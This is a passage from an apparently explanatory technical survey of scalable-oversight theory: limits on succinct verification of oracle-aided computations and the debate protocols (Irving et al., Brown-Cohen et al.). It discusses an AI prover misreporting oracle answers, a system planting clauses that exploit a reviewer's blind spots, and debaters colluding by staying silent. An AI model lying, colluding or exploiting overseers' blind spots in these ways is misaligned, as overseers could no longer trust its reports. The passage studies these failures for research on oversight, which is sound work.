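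Restricting the cheating prover's computing power does not help because the attack takes little computation. In the parity version, the cheating prover asks the lawyer about all $t$ clauses to find out which claim would be false, then runs the honest prover's program once. It does not have to break a hash function or solve any other hard problem. If the honest prover is efficient, as it must be in any practical protocol, so is the cheating prover, and a cryptographic assumption strong enough to stop the attack would also stop the honest prover.

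### What earlier work had proved

Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, had already proved similar limits for probabilistically checkable proofs. With a random oracle, some problem can be solved in $t$ steps but has no such proof with a verifier running in time $o(t)$. Another problem has solutions that can be checked in $t$ steps, but even a polynomial-time verifier cannot manage with reading only $o(t)$ places in the proof. Both results hold for almost every oracle.

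Chiesa and Liu's first hard problem is a chain of questions. The procedure starts with a string of $n$ bits and asks the oracle $n$ yes/no questions derived from it. The answers form a new string of $n$ bits, which determines the next $n$ questions, and so on for $t/n$ rounds. Changing the answers in one round can change the rest of the chain, including the final string. Chiesa and Liu show that the verifier must look at about a third of the rounds to catch such a change. They also choose the strings to be very different from one another, so that even writing down the questions takes time proportional to $t$.

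The same limits apply to interactive oracle proofs, in which the prover sends several long texts and the verifier sends random challenges in between. Many efficient arguments are built from these proofs. Chiesa and Liu convert such a protocol into a single text that contains the prover's reply to every possible challenge. The text may be exponentially long, but the verifier reads no more than it did in the original protocol. The conversion works here because a probabilistically checkable proof must be sound against every text, however long it takes to write.

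Barbara and colleagues had to strengthen these results in three ways. They limit only the verifier's queries, whereas Chiesa and Liu's result for deterministic computations limits the verifier's total running time. Their cheating prover must be efficient, whereas for a probabilistically checkable proof it is enough that a misleading text exists. They also need the attack to work for a typical oracle, not just a tiny fraction of oracles, because the soundness of an argument is averaged over oracles.

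Another method could have avoided this extra work. Chiesa and Yogev (2020), in *Barriers for Succinct Arguments in the Random Oracle Model*, showed how to turn any succinct argument that uses a random oracle into an interactive oracle proof. Barbara and colleagues adapted this method to oracle-aided computations and combined it with Chiesa and Liu's limits. For deterministic computations, the result covers only protocols in which the number of verifier queries times the number of honest prover queries is $o(t)$. In the contract example, an honest prover that asks the lawyer about every clause makes a million queries, so the product is at least a million even if the client asks only one question. The result would therefore not cover any realistic protocol.

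Limits on probabilistically checkable proofs do not always apply to arguments. Chiesa and Liu also rule out short-cut proofs of this kind for nondeterministic computations with random low-degree oracles, but Barbara and colleagues point out that succinct arguments with computational soundness exist for such oracles.

Practical questions in cryptography motivated both papers. Many applications need proofs about computations that use a hash function thousands of times, and the work of proving grows with the size of the circuit that computes the function. If a proof system could treat the hash function as an oracle, the circuit's size would no longer matter. Chiesa and Liu take their results as strong evidence that engineers have to design special hash functions with small circuits.

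Barbara and colleagues were interested in incrementally verifiable computation, which Valiant introduced in 2008. At each stage of a long computation, the prover updates a short proof that everything so far is correct. The prover can do this by proving that the latest step is correct and that the previous proof passes its check. If that check queries a random oracle, the new proof has to verify a computation that queries the oracle. Their theorem implies that no incremental scheme with a random oracle can handle computations that query the same oracle. It leaves open whether such schemes exist for programs that don't query the oracle.

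### The premises of the proof

The proof relies on four premises. Most of the protocols that achieve succinct verification for oracle-aided computations drop one of them.

- **The output may hinge on any single answer.** The cheating prover lies about one clause, and this has to be enough to make its claim false. Suppose instead that the output stayed the same unless at least 10,000 of the million answers changed. The prover would then have to lie about at least 10,000 clauses. If it had to commit to a list of answers first, a client that compared 300 random entries with the lawyer's answers would catch it with probability 95%. Protocols for robust computations build on this idea.
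- **The answers do not constrain one another.** After the prover changes one answer, the list must still be one that the oracle could have produced. Suppose the answers were numbers and the client knew that they lay on a straight line. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the prover would have to change almost all the answers, and a single random question would probably expose it. Low-degree oracles have a more general form of this structure.
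- **The client can check an answer only by asking again.** Nothing about a false answer shows that it did not come from the lawyer. If the lawyer signed every answer, the prover would need to forge a signature to lie about clause $i$. With signed oracles, the client can check the answers without asking the lawyer anything.
- **The client has no ally.** The only other party that talks to the client is the prover, and it will not mention clause $i$. A debate adds an opponent that can.

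A random oracle satisfies the second premise, since a million answers give no information about the next one. An oracle that the client can learn is the opposite extreme. If the lawyer rejected exactly the clauses that mention a penalty, and the client knew that the lawyer followed some simple rule of this kind, a few questions could reveal the rule. The client could then replace the lawyer with a program and use an ordinary succinct argument. Chiesa and Liu expected proofs to be possible for oracles that are easy to learn and impossible for those that are hard enough to learn. But nobody has found a precise condition that separates the two cases, and Barbara and colleagues list this as an open problem for arguments as well.

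The AND proof assumes only that the client cannot rule out in advance either a lawyer who accepts every clause or one who rejects a single clause, so a protocol has to work for both. This is a weaker assumption than a random oracle. The proof would not apply if the client knew, for example, that a lawyer who objects to one clause always objects to many others.

### What the theorems allow

The client can always run the whole procedure itself, and the theorems do not rule out savings by a constant factor. Under the AND rule, a client who tolerates an error probability of 1/3 can ask just half the questions, as the random check of 500,000 clauses shows. At an hour per question, that check still takes 250 years of a lawyer's working time, and a client who wants to be nearly certain must ask almost all the questions.

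Many particular computations are also easy to check. The theorems show only that some problem is hard for each time bound $t$, so they do not apply to every procedure that makes $t$ queries. Suppose the rule is majority and the lawyer accepts 700,000 of the million clauses. The probability that the lawyer accepts half or fewer of the clauses in a random sample of 100 is below one in 10,000, so the client can be confident of the result without a prover. If the lawyer accepts only 500,001 clauses, the same sample is no more reliable than a coin toss.

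The impossibility proof for the AND rule applies only to claims of "yes", because a prover can prove a "no" by naming a bad clause.

The client can also refute a false "yes" with one question if somebody else knows which clause is unacceptable. Anyone who has found that clause 481,516 is unacceptable can tell the client its number, and the client can ask the lawyer about it. This also works for parity if the prover has to send its full list of answers. If the list gives the wrong parity, at least one entry must be false, and an opponent that knows the lawyer's opinions can point to it. Finding the false entry may take a million questions, but the client does not have to ask them.

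## How well human judgment, experiments and the web fit the model

The impossibility proof assumes a lawyer who always gives the same answer about a clause, regardless of earlier questions and of whether the prover or the client is asking. Real lawyers, laboratories and websites do not fully meet these conditions.

Record-keeping removes some of the differences. If a clerk records the first answer to each question and repeats it whenever the question recurs, a source whose answers vary becomes a function. If earlier questions influence later answers, the procedure can include the earlier questions in each new one, so that the same text always comes with the same history. These steps make the answers consistent, but they don't correct a wrong first answer, and both parties have to trust the clerk.

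### Human judgment

Chiesa and colleagues describe an AI system that reads an employee's confidential medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The correct conclusion is defined by a procedure in which a physician answers the underlying medical questions. The physician is the oracle, the AI system the prover, and the employer the verifier.

The model fits this case only if it does not matter which physician answers. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* (Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues, 2019) measured agreement between experts on a similar question. Four psychiatrists rated each patient's capacity for alternative work from 0 to 100%, one after interviewing the patient and three after watching the recording. In a study of 30 patients, 61.6% of the pairs of ratings were within 25 percentage points of each other. In a later study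 of 40 patients, the psychiatrists had more training and the figure was 73.6%. In both studies, differences between the patients accounted for less than half of the variation in the ratings. An earlier survey asked more than 600 Swiss psychiatrists, lawyers, judges and insurers how large a difference between two experts' ratings was acceptable, and about three quarters or more of each group put the limit at 25 points or lower.

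Suppose the prover asks one of these psychiatrists and the verifier asks another. If the verifier treats a gap of more than 25 points as a lie, it will reject an honest report about a quarter of the time, even after the extra training. If it tolerates larger gaps, a cheating prover can exaggerate by that much without being caught.

Agreement also depends on the question. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, a further analysis of the same studies, reports 82.4% agreement about self-care but only 15.2% about endurance. According to *Functional Interviewing Was Associated With Improved Agreement Among Expert Psychiatrists*, experts agreed more when the interview had covered more work-related topics. The formal model allows for effects of wording, because two wordings are different strings and a function can give them different answers. But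 the procedure must then fix the wording in advance, or a prover could choose a wording that produces an answer in its favor.

People also disagree with their own earlier answers. In *Inconsistency of expert judgment-based estimates of software development effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) had seven software professionals estimate some tasks twice over three months. Two estimates of the same task by the same person differed by 71% on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for this by modeling each answer as an independent random draw, and they extend debate to these noisy oracles. Independence is still an idealization, since a person who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it.

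Asking more people removes only the errors they make independently. If 15 lawyers each misjudge a clause independently with probability 20%, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. If all 15 learned the same mistaken rule, the majority is wrong as often as any one of them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travels through an ether, so polling more of them would have confirmed the error. Many judges also share confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for a view one already holds. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that research on scalable oversight has rarely studied it.

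Agreement is therefore weak evidence that the experts are right. *Use of a structured functional evaluation process for independent medical evaluations*, the design paper for the psychiatric studies, notes that reliable evaluations can still be invalid. Evaluations of work capacity have no independent standard to be checked against.

### Experiments

The other case that Chiesa and colleagues discuss is a drug candidate designed by an AI system. The molecule's owner claims it has certain properties, and a prospective partner wants evidence before investing. Here the oracle is an assay, a laboratory test that measures a property such as toxicity or how strongly the molecule binds to its target.

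Assays are noisy, particularly across laboratories. *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources Is a Source of Significant Noise* (Landrum and Riniker, 2024) compared published measurements of the same compound against the same target. The two values differed by more than a factor of ten in 27% of cases, and in 13% of cases when the recorded test conditions mostly matched. If the procedure uses an assay to decide whether a molecule is potent enough, two laboratories may therefore give different answers. The parties can reduce the risk of disagreement by agreeing on one laboratory and one method, or by requiring a wide margin above the threshold.

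In the model a query is a complete string, but the published description of an experiment is rarely complete. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments and found that none of the papers described them in enough detail to do so without the original authors' help. The project completed 50. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington et al., 2021) reports that where the original experiment had found an effect, the median effect in the repeat was 85% smaller. A smaller effect in the repeat does not show which result is wrong, because the first may have been a fluke or the second laboratory may have unknowingly made a different query.

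A query in the model also reveals nothing confidential, but an assay needs a physical sample. A partner who receives one could analyze it and recover the molecule's structure, which is the owner's trade secret. The employer in the medical case has the same problem, since a second physician would need the confidential records.

Chiesa and colleagues prove that in general no protocol can resolve this conflict. Their proof uses a random oracle and a claim that amounts to "some molecule passes all of these tests". The verifier must know the molecule's structure to have it tested, and without that test the prover could have invented the results. The theorem holds even if the verifier runs much longer than the original computation, so this obstacle is separate from the one that rules out succinct verification.

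### The web

A procedure that looks something up on the web can treat a page's address as the question and the page's text as the answer. The text may change or the page may disappear between the prover's visit and the verifier's. The Pew Research Center (2024), in *When Online Content Disappears*, found that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible in October 2023, as were 8% of pages that existed in 2023.

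A versioned snapshot, which is a dated archive copy, solves this problem. The question becomes "What did this page contain in the March 1 copy?", and both parties can use a public fingerprint of the copy to confirm they are reading the same text. Chen and colleagues model the web as a database with a fixed entry at every position, which describes a snapshot much better than the live web. However, a snapshot goes out of date and omits whatever the archive did not collect.

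Web pages that contradict each other do not violate the definition of an oracle, because they answer different queries. The procedure has to specify which page to rely on, or how to combine them.

Planted pages are harder to deal with, because a snapshot preserves them too. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined image collections that list web addresses instead of storing the images. Some addresses were on expired domains, and an attacker could have bought enough of these domains for $60 to control 0.01% of the images in a large collection. They also showed that an attacker who can predict when an archive will copy a Wikipedia article can insert false text just beforehand. Editors may remove the text from the live page within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot.

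### Must a safety result relativize?

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, argues that an interactive-proof result must relativize, meaning it must hold for every oracle, to be relevant to AI safety. Oversight is meant to check whether an AI system's work meets human standards. People can answer questions about this, but they cannot supply the program text or the extra values that methods like sumcheck need. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason. Nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have, and a result that relativizes does not depend on a guess about them.

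The institute offers this as a rule of thumb for tasks that people have to judge. The ordinary methods remain available for tasks with an exact specification, such as a mathematical proof that a program can check. Relativizing is also not enough, since a protocol can work with every oracle and still assume an honest opponent who does not exist.

The rule requires a protocol to use the oracle only by asking questions, and to work for every possible function. The first requirement follows because nobody can inspect human judgment. The second is stricter than an overseer needs, since the protocol only has to work for the people who will actually answer. If their judgment has a known regularity, a protocol may exploit it even if the same protocol would fail with a random oracle. Chen and colleagues take a step in this direction with their protocol for low-degree oracles, and ask whether something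 similar is possible for a broader class of "learnable" oracles.

### Predictable answers and broader questions

No real source behaves like a random oracle. A lawyer who accepts a clause will usually accept the same clause with a different company name in it, and an experienced colleague can guess most of the lawyer's answers. This predictability may make efficient verification possible in practice despite the impossibility result, but how much it helps depends on which answers remain uncertain and how the procedure uses them.

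Suppose the client has a program that predicts the lawyer's answers and marks 990,000 of the million predictions as certain and 10,000 as doubtful. If the certain ones are always right, the client needs to ask only about the doubtful clauses, which eliminates 99% of the questions. The impossibility proof still applies to the doubtful clauses. Under the AND rule, if all the certain answers are "acceptable" and error probabilities of 1/3 are tolerable, the client has to ask about at least 5,000 of them.

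A program that is right about 99.9% of the clauses but does not flag its doubtful predictions is much less useful here. It is wrong about 1,000 of the million clauses, and under the AND rule any one of those errors could change the output. Under the majority rule, the same program would be enough by itself if it predicted that 700,000 clauses were acceptable, because 1,000 errors could not change the result.

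To reduce its own queries, the client needs a predictor it can trust. The provers in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work can predict human judgment, but a prover that can predict an answer can also misreport it.

Asking a broader question can reduce the number of queries without reducing the work. "Is every clause in this contract acceptable?" counts as a single query, but the lawyer has to read a million clauses to answer it. A broader question saves effort only if the source can answer it with less work than the questions it replaces, which a random oracle cannot do. Laboratories sometimes can. They can mix blood samples from ten people and test the mixture for an infection, and a negative result clears all ten with one test.

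Patterns found in ordinary cases may also fail in the case at hand, especially if the prover helped create it. An AI system trained to get contracts approved may have written the one unusual clause that the lawyer would reject and the client's program would accept. The impossibility proof for the AND rule assumes only that the client cannot rule out a single such clause. Patterns therefore weaken the impossibility result most when the client knows where they hold, or when a few exceptions would change the output little or not at all.

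### A lying prover and a mistaken oracle

Suppose the lawyer considers clause 481,516 unacceptable, but the AI system reports that the lawyer accepted it. The client can expose the false report by asking the lawyer. If the lawyer instead accepts the clause but a court would strike it down, the AI system's report is truthful, and asking the lawyer again only confirms the answer. The protocols for oracle-aided computation address the first problem. They establish what the procedure outputs given the oracle's answers, whether or not those answers are right, and a signature on each answer shows only where it came from.

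In an experiment by Guan and colleagues, the oracle is a program that tries to recognize a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It is right for only 59.4% of random pixel selections. The procedure shows it many selections from one image and checks whether most of its answers favor a given digit. The protocol verifies that majority, so if the program consistently mistook a particular 5 for a 6, an honest prover would prove that the majority favored 6.

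Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can verify a computation when the oracle is wrong on some of the queries. One proposed modification of debate assumes that the human judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, say 1%, without assuming which ones. The debater who disputes a claim may overrule the judge on up to that share of questions. The protocol requires this debater to fix in advance which questions it would overrule, for example by saving a copy of the model that answers "overrule" or "keep" for any question. The verifier then tests the copy on random questions to check that it stays within the limit.

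In the contract example, the disputing debater could change 10,000 answers. A majority of 700,000 acceptable clauses would still be a majority after those changes, but under the AND rule a single change is enough to defeat a claim of "yes". The modification therefore protects only conclusions that do not depend on a few answers.

It also depends on which questions the 1% refers to. A lawyer may misjudge 1% of the clauses in ordinary contracts but most of those in a contract written to exploit the lawyer's blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues expect training to push systems toward such blind spots, because a system rewarded for human approval learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. The error rate is also hard to measure, because measuring it requires correct answers for comparison. A larger panel with more time can supply them for some questions, but for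 others no better authority exists.

Debate may also correct judges' own false beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), about half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Their overall accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.61% after it, so more than 40% of their judgments were still wrong. On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

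Bowkis and colleagues discuss two further approaches for tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Developers could train a system on similar tasks that people can judge reliably and hope that what it learns carries over, but this requires predicting how the system will behave on tasks where nobody can check it. They could also break a hard task into parts that are easier to judge, but they would still have to combine the partial answers, which can go wrong even if each answer is right. For example, ten safety tests that share a hidden assumption provide much less evidence than ten independent ones. A procedure that counts them as independent will produce an overconfident result, and a protocol that verifies the procedure's output will confirm it.

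## Assuming an honest opponent: debate

Debate adds a second prover, the opponent, which argues against the claim. The client has no such opponent in the impossibility proof. If the opponent knows the lawyer's answers and wants to expose a false claim, the client can check the parity of a million answers by asking the lawyer a single question.

### Finding one false answer in 20 rounds

The prover claims a parity for the whole contract and then states the parity of each half. The client checks that these two parities add up to the claimed one. The opponent picks a half whose parity it says is wrong, the prover splits that half in two, and they repeat this until one clause is left. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, a million clauses take twenty rounds. By then the prover has committed to an answer about that clause, and the client asks the lawyer whether it is correct.

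Suppose a contract has eight clauses and the lawyer's answers are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. Five clauses are acceptable, so the parity is odd, but the prover claims it is even.

| Clauses in dispute | Claimed parity | Prover on the first half | Prover on the second half | Opponent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | even | odd (true) | odd (false) | 5 to 8 |
| 5 to 8 | odd | odd (true) | even (false) | 7 and 8 |
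| 7 and 8 | even | clause 7 acceptable (true) | clause 8 acceptable (false) | clause 8 |

The lawyer says that clause 8 is unacceptable, and the client rejects the claim.

If the prover's claim is false, the opponent can always pick a false half, because two true parities cannot add up to a false one. If the claim is true, an honest prover states only true parities, so a dishonest opponent cannot win whichever halves it picks. The protocol therefore gives the right result as long as the party on the side of the truth plays correctly. It also works for the majority rule, with counts in place of parities.

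The protocol of Chang and colleagues also narrows a dispute by repeated halving, but its verifier chooses each half at random and will probably miss the error. In debate, the opponent chooses the halves, and its 20 choices identify a false answer. The impossibility proof does not apply because it assumes the client receives no information about which answer is false.

To play this role, the opponent has to know the answers, because it can't tell whether a claimed parity for 500,000 clauses is wrong without knowing all 500,000. An opponent that predicts the lawyer correctly for 99.9% of clauses would make about 500 mistakes in each half, and its parity would be no more reliable than a coin toss. The opponent must also want the client to find the error. If it deliberately picks a half with a true parity, the prover can answer truthfully from then on, and the client accepts the false claim.

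### Debate between unlimited provers

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one system's gain is the other's loss.

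To study what such a game can achieve, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a polynomial-time program $H$. If the debaters play perfectly, debates with polynomially many statements can decide every problem in PSPACE. The proof uses the standard fact that any such problem is equivalent to a question of the form

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

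The question is whether the first player has a move $x_0$ such that, whatever the second player replies, the first player has another move, and so on until $H$ declares the first player the winner. The debaters play this game. Debate cannot decide any problem outside PSPACE, for the same reason that interactive proofs cannot.

Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result relativizes. The judge evaluates $H$ only on strings the debaters have written, so $H$ can make ordinary oracle queries and never needs a value like the one at $(5, 3)$ in the sumcheck example. Adding a second prover with opposing interests therefore restores the power that a single prover loses when an oracle is added.

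The theorem's weakness is that it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below $2^n$. One debater states the count for the whole range and for each half, the other picks a half, and after $n$ rounds the judge tests a single number. But the honest debater has to know the counts, and the best algorithm the paper cites takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, which is infeasible for $n = 200$. A liar could make up a count, and no real opponent could tell which half was wrong. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect trained systems to solve all of PSPACE.

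They also point out that halving a dispute works perfectly when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition. But people often weigh several lines of evidence together without being able to write down how, and it is unclear whether narrowing the dispute to one piece of evidence leads to the right result in those cases.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the honest debater to polynomial time. In their definition, prover $A$ argues for "yes" and prover $B$ for "no". A $(P_{\text{time}}, V_{\text{time}}, q)$-debate protocol specifies honest provers that run in time $P_{\text{time}}$ and a verifier that runs in time $V_{\text{time}}$ and makes $q$ oracle queries. It must satisfy two conditions for some constants $c > 1/2 > s$:

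- If the correct answer is "yes" and $A$ follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability at least $c$, whatever $B$ does.
- If the correct answer is "no" and $B$ follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability at most $s$, whatever $A$ does.

The dishonest side may have unlimited computing power. The protocol is doubly efficient if $P_{\text{time}}$ is polynomial in the input length, $V_{\text{time}}$ is at most linear in the lengths of the input and a query, and $q$ is sublinear or, ideally, constant.

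Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove three main theorems for computations that take $T$ steps. In the table, $S$ is the memory the computation uses, $l$ is the length of an oracle query, and $K$ measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the oracle. $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors.

| Type of computation | Honest prover's time | Verifier's time | Verifier's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
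| Fixed oracle answers, memory $S$ | $O(T \log T)$ | $O(S \log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Fixed oracle answers, with cross-examination | $O(T \log T)$ | $O(l \log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Random oracle answers, with cross-examination | $O(K^2\, T \log T)$ | $O(K^2 + l \log T)$ | $O(K^2)$ |

The protocol for limited memory extends the parity example to any computation. $A$ states the complete contents of the memory halfway through the computation, instead of a parity. $B$ picks the half that it says contains the error, and they repeat this on the chosen half until a single step is left, after about $\log T$ rounds. The verifier checks this step itself with at most one oracle query. (The protocol box in the 2023 version swaps the two cases and would continue with the half that $B$ did not pick, but the proof has them correct.) An honest $A$ runs the computation once, and an honest $B$ does a similar amount of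 work. The extra factor of $\log T$ comes from keeping track of the position in memory.

The verifier has to read all the memory snapshots. In the parity version, the snapshots are tiny because the procedure stores only the current clause number and the parity so far. If the procedure builds up a long report, every snapshot is as long as the report.

Cross-examination removes this problem. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) introduced the technique, which lets the parties question independent copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. This makes it harder to keep a lie consistent, as with the separate provers for quantum computations. With a language model, the questioner can run several copies or delete the earlier messages from the model's context. The verifier may also read only selected parts of the debate.

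The protocol is then simple. $A$ writes out every step of the computation, $B$ names one step that it says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. In the parity version, $A$ would also list the running parity after each answer, so the client would only need to redo one addition or ask the lawyer about one clause.

Both protocols for fixed answers have $c = 1$ and $s = 0$, so the honest side always wins.

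The theorems also cover tasks that require the prover to find a solution, such as the contract with $t$ optional provisions from the impossibility proof. $A$ first writes down a solution, and the two then debate whether it passes the check. An honest $B$ only has to find a wrong step in that check, not search for a solution itself. However, the theorem counts only the work that an honest $A$ does after it has a solution.

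### When the oracle's answers vary

If the lawyer sometimes accepts a clause and sometimes rejects it, a single question cannot show that a reported answer was false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have $A$ report probabilities. Each time the procedure asks the oracle something, the debate goes through these steps:

1. $A$ states the probability $\hat p$ that the answer is 1.
2. $A$ and $B$ each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They get these numbers by questioning independent copies of each other, so that neither side can choose its number after seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part.
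3. $A$ records the answer 1 if the result is at most $\hat p$, and 0 otherwise.
4. $B$ can stop the debate and dispute $\hat p$. The verifier then puts the question to the oracle many times and compares the share of 1s with $\hat p$.

For example, suppose $A$ states a probability of 0.75 and the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.91. They add up to 1.53. Dropping the whole part leaves 0.53, which is below 0.75, so $A$ records a 1. If at least one of the numbers is truly random, so is the result, and neither side can control it. If $B$ never objects, the verifier accepts when the last recorded bit, the output of the computation, is 1.

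Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. $A$ leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of human raters would call it flawed. If $B$ objects, the verifier asks raters about this one study, and $A$ wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

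A cheating prover could misstate every probability by too little for the verifier to notice. Suppose the lawyer accepts each of a million clauses with probability $1 - 0.0000012$. Under the AND rule, the procedure returns "yes" only about 30% of the time, so the correct answer is "no". If $A$ states a probability of 1 for every clause, the output is always "yes". $B$ can dispute any of these statements, but the verifier would have to ask the lawyer about the disputed clause more than 800,000 times, on average, before the lawyer rejected it.

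The theorem rules out such cases with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much small changes in the oracle can change the output. A computation $M$ is $K$-Lipschitz at an oracle $\mathcal{O}$ if, for every other oracle $\mathcal{O}'$ and every input $x$,

$$\left|\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)=1] - \Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}'}(x)=1]\right| < K \cdot \sup_z \left|\Pr[\mathcal{O}(z)=1] - \Pr[\mathcal{O}'(z)=1]\right|.$$

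The right-hand side is $K$ times the largest change in the probability of any single answer. In the AND example, changes of 0.0000012 move the output probability by 70 percentage points, so $K$ is at least 580,000. Under the majority rule, if the lawyer accepts each clause with probability 70%, those probabilities have to fall by about 20 points before the result changes, so $K$ is only about 5.

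The proof shows that a prover whose statements all stay within the tolerance is in effect running the procedure honestly with a slightly different oracle. The Lipschitz condition then limits how much this difference can change the output. The theorem gives $c = 3/5$ and $s = 2/5$, and a majority vote over about 130 debates would reduce both error probabilities to about 1%.

The number of queries grows with $K^2$, so the protocol saves queries on long computations only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. The constant factor is also very large. The verifier tolerates a deviation of $1/(4d)$, where $d$ is $150K$ rounded up, and takes $192\, d^2 \ln 100$ samples. With $K = 1$, it has to measure a probability to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million samples. If the procedure makes only a million queries, the client would use fewer by running it all itself. The constants could probably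 be much smaller, because with $K = 1$ a few thousand samples are enough to detect an error of five percentage points, and such an error moves the output probability by less than five points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also verified a version of the theorem, with different constants, in the proof checker Lean.

### How much of the debate the verifier must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies a different measure, debate query complexity. For a yes/no function, this is the smallest number of bits that a verifier must read, from the input and the debate together, to get the right answer every time. The definition does not limit the length of the debate or the debaters' computing power.

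A function computed by a circuit of $s$ logic gates has debate query complexity at most $\log_2 s + 3$. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output is wrong. The verifier reads the $\log_2 s$ bits of the name and three more bits for the gate's output and two inputs. The parity of a million answers can be computed with about a million gates, so the verifier reads 23 bits. Twenty of these name the gate, and at most two are answers from the lawyer.

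The main theorem is that the functions with debate query complexity $O(\log n)$, where $n$ is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. These are the problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and a polynomial-length hint that depends only on $n$. To show that $O(\log n)$ bits are enough, the proof starts from the debates of Irving and colleagues, in which the verifier may need polynomial time to judge the result. One debater writes out the verifier's calculation, and the other points to an error in it. The verifier then checks one gate instead of doing the whole calculation.

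In the other direction, a verifier that reads $k$ bits, choosing each after seeing the ones before, can read fewer than $2^k$ different positions across all possible debates. If $k$ is $O(\log n)$, this number is polynomial in $n$, so the debaters can leave out all other positions and the hint can contain a complete table of the verifier's behavior. By the same count, a function that depends on all $n$ input bits needs at least about $\log_2 n$ queries. Letting the verifier toss coins lowers this bound by at most 3 queries.

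For a million-bit input, the method needs around 20 queries if the problem's circuit is about as large as the input, and about 63 if the circuit has $n^3$ gates. The paper's conclusion that around 20 queries are enough, however complex the problem, is therefore too broad. The theorem also doesn't cover human judgment as an oracle or debaters with limited computing power, both of which the paper lists as open problems.

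### Why the opponent would be honest

All these theorems assume that the side that is right follows the protocol. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AI models with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of which is truthful. The assumption of truthfulness particularly worries them.

The theorems on doubly-efficient debate partly answer Chen and colleagues' objection about equal abilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already emphasized in their 2024 ICML slides that the honest side wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The two sides do not have to be equally able, but the honest side must be able to carry out the procedure, predict the oracle's answers and find the wrong step. The theorems guarantee this only for computations whose full record people could check step by step. In other tasks, a liar may be able to construct an argument whose flaw the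 honest side cannot find.

The theorems also assume that the provers have exact access to the oracle, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximate access would be enough. Two copies of one model probably make many of the same mistakes. If both honestly but wrongly predict that the lawyer accepts clause 481,516, the opponent does not object and the client never asks the lawyer.

Proponents of debate train both models to win, without assuming that either values truth for its own sake. If a claim is false, the opponent can win by exposing the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the side with the correct answer always has an efficient strategy with the higher expected reward. In the proposal of Irving and colleagues, both debaters may argue for the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. The approach rests on what they call their central claim, that "it is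 harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that experiments are needed to determine whether this is true in any particular setting.

They tested it with a judge program that had to recognize handwritten digits from six pixels, like the oracle in the experiment by Guan and colleagues. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters had to name their digits in advance, and the liar did much better without this rule. The task also gave the honest debater an unusual advantage because neither debater could misreport a pixel.

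Even if honesty is the best strategy, training may not make the models honest or keep them honest. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest, then forget how to point out lies because they no longer encounter any, and one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a mix of earlier versions sometimes prevents such cycles, but is not guaranteed to.

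Collusion would remove the benefit of debate. If the prover lies about one clause and the opponent doesn't challenge it, they act as a single cheating prover. Each can behave exactly as an honest debater would if the lie were true, so the impossibility proof applies again. A zero-sum game gives the models no reason to collude as long as each cares only about winning. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose accepting the prover's output after training whenever the opponent raises no objection, without asking a human, so a false claim is accepted if the opponent merely stays silent.

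*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what else developers would need to argue from debate that a system is safe. According to the summary in UK AISI's online version, they need assurance that training explores enough strategies, a solution to the problem of flaws that the honest side cannot find, and good human input. Together with debate, these would ensure that training rewards the right behavior. Developers would also have to keep training the system while it is in use, and even then the argument covers only low-stakes settings. The proponents therefore accept much of what Chen and colleagues say about incentives, but treat it as a set of problems to solve rather than a reason to give up on debate.

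### Correct verdicts and hidden aims

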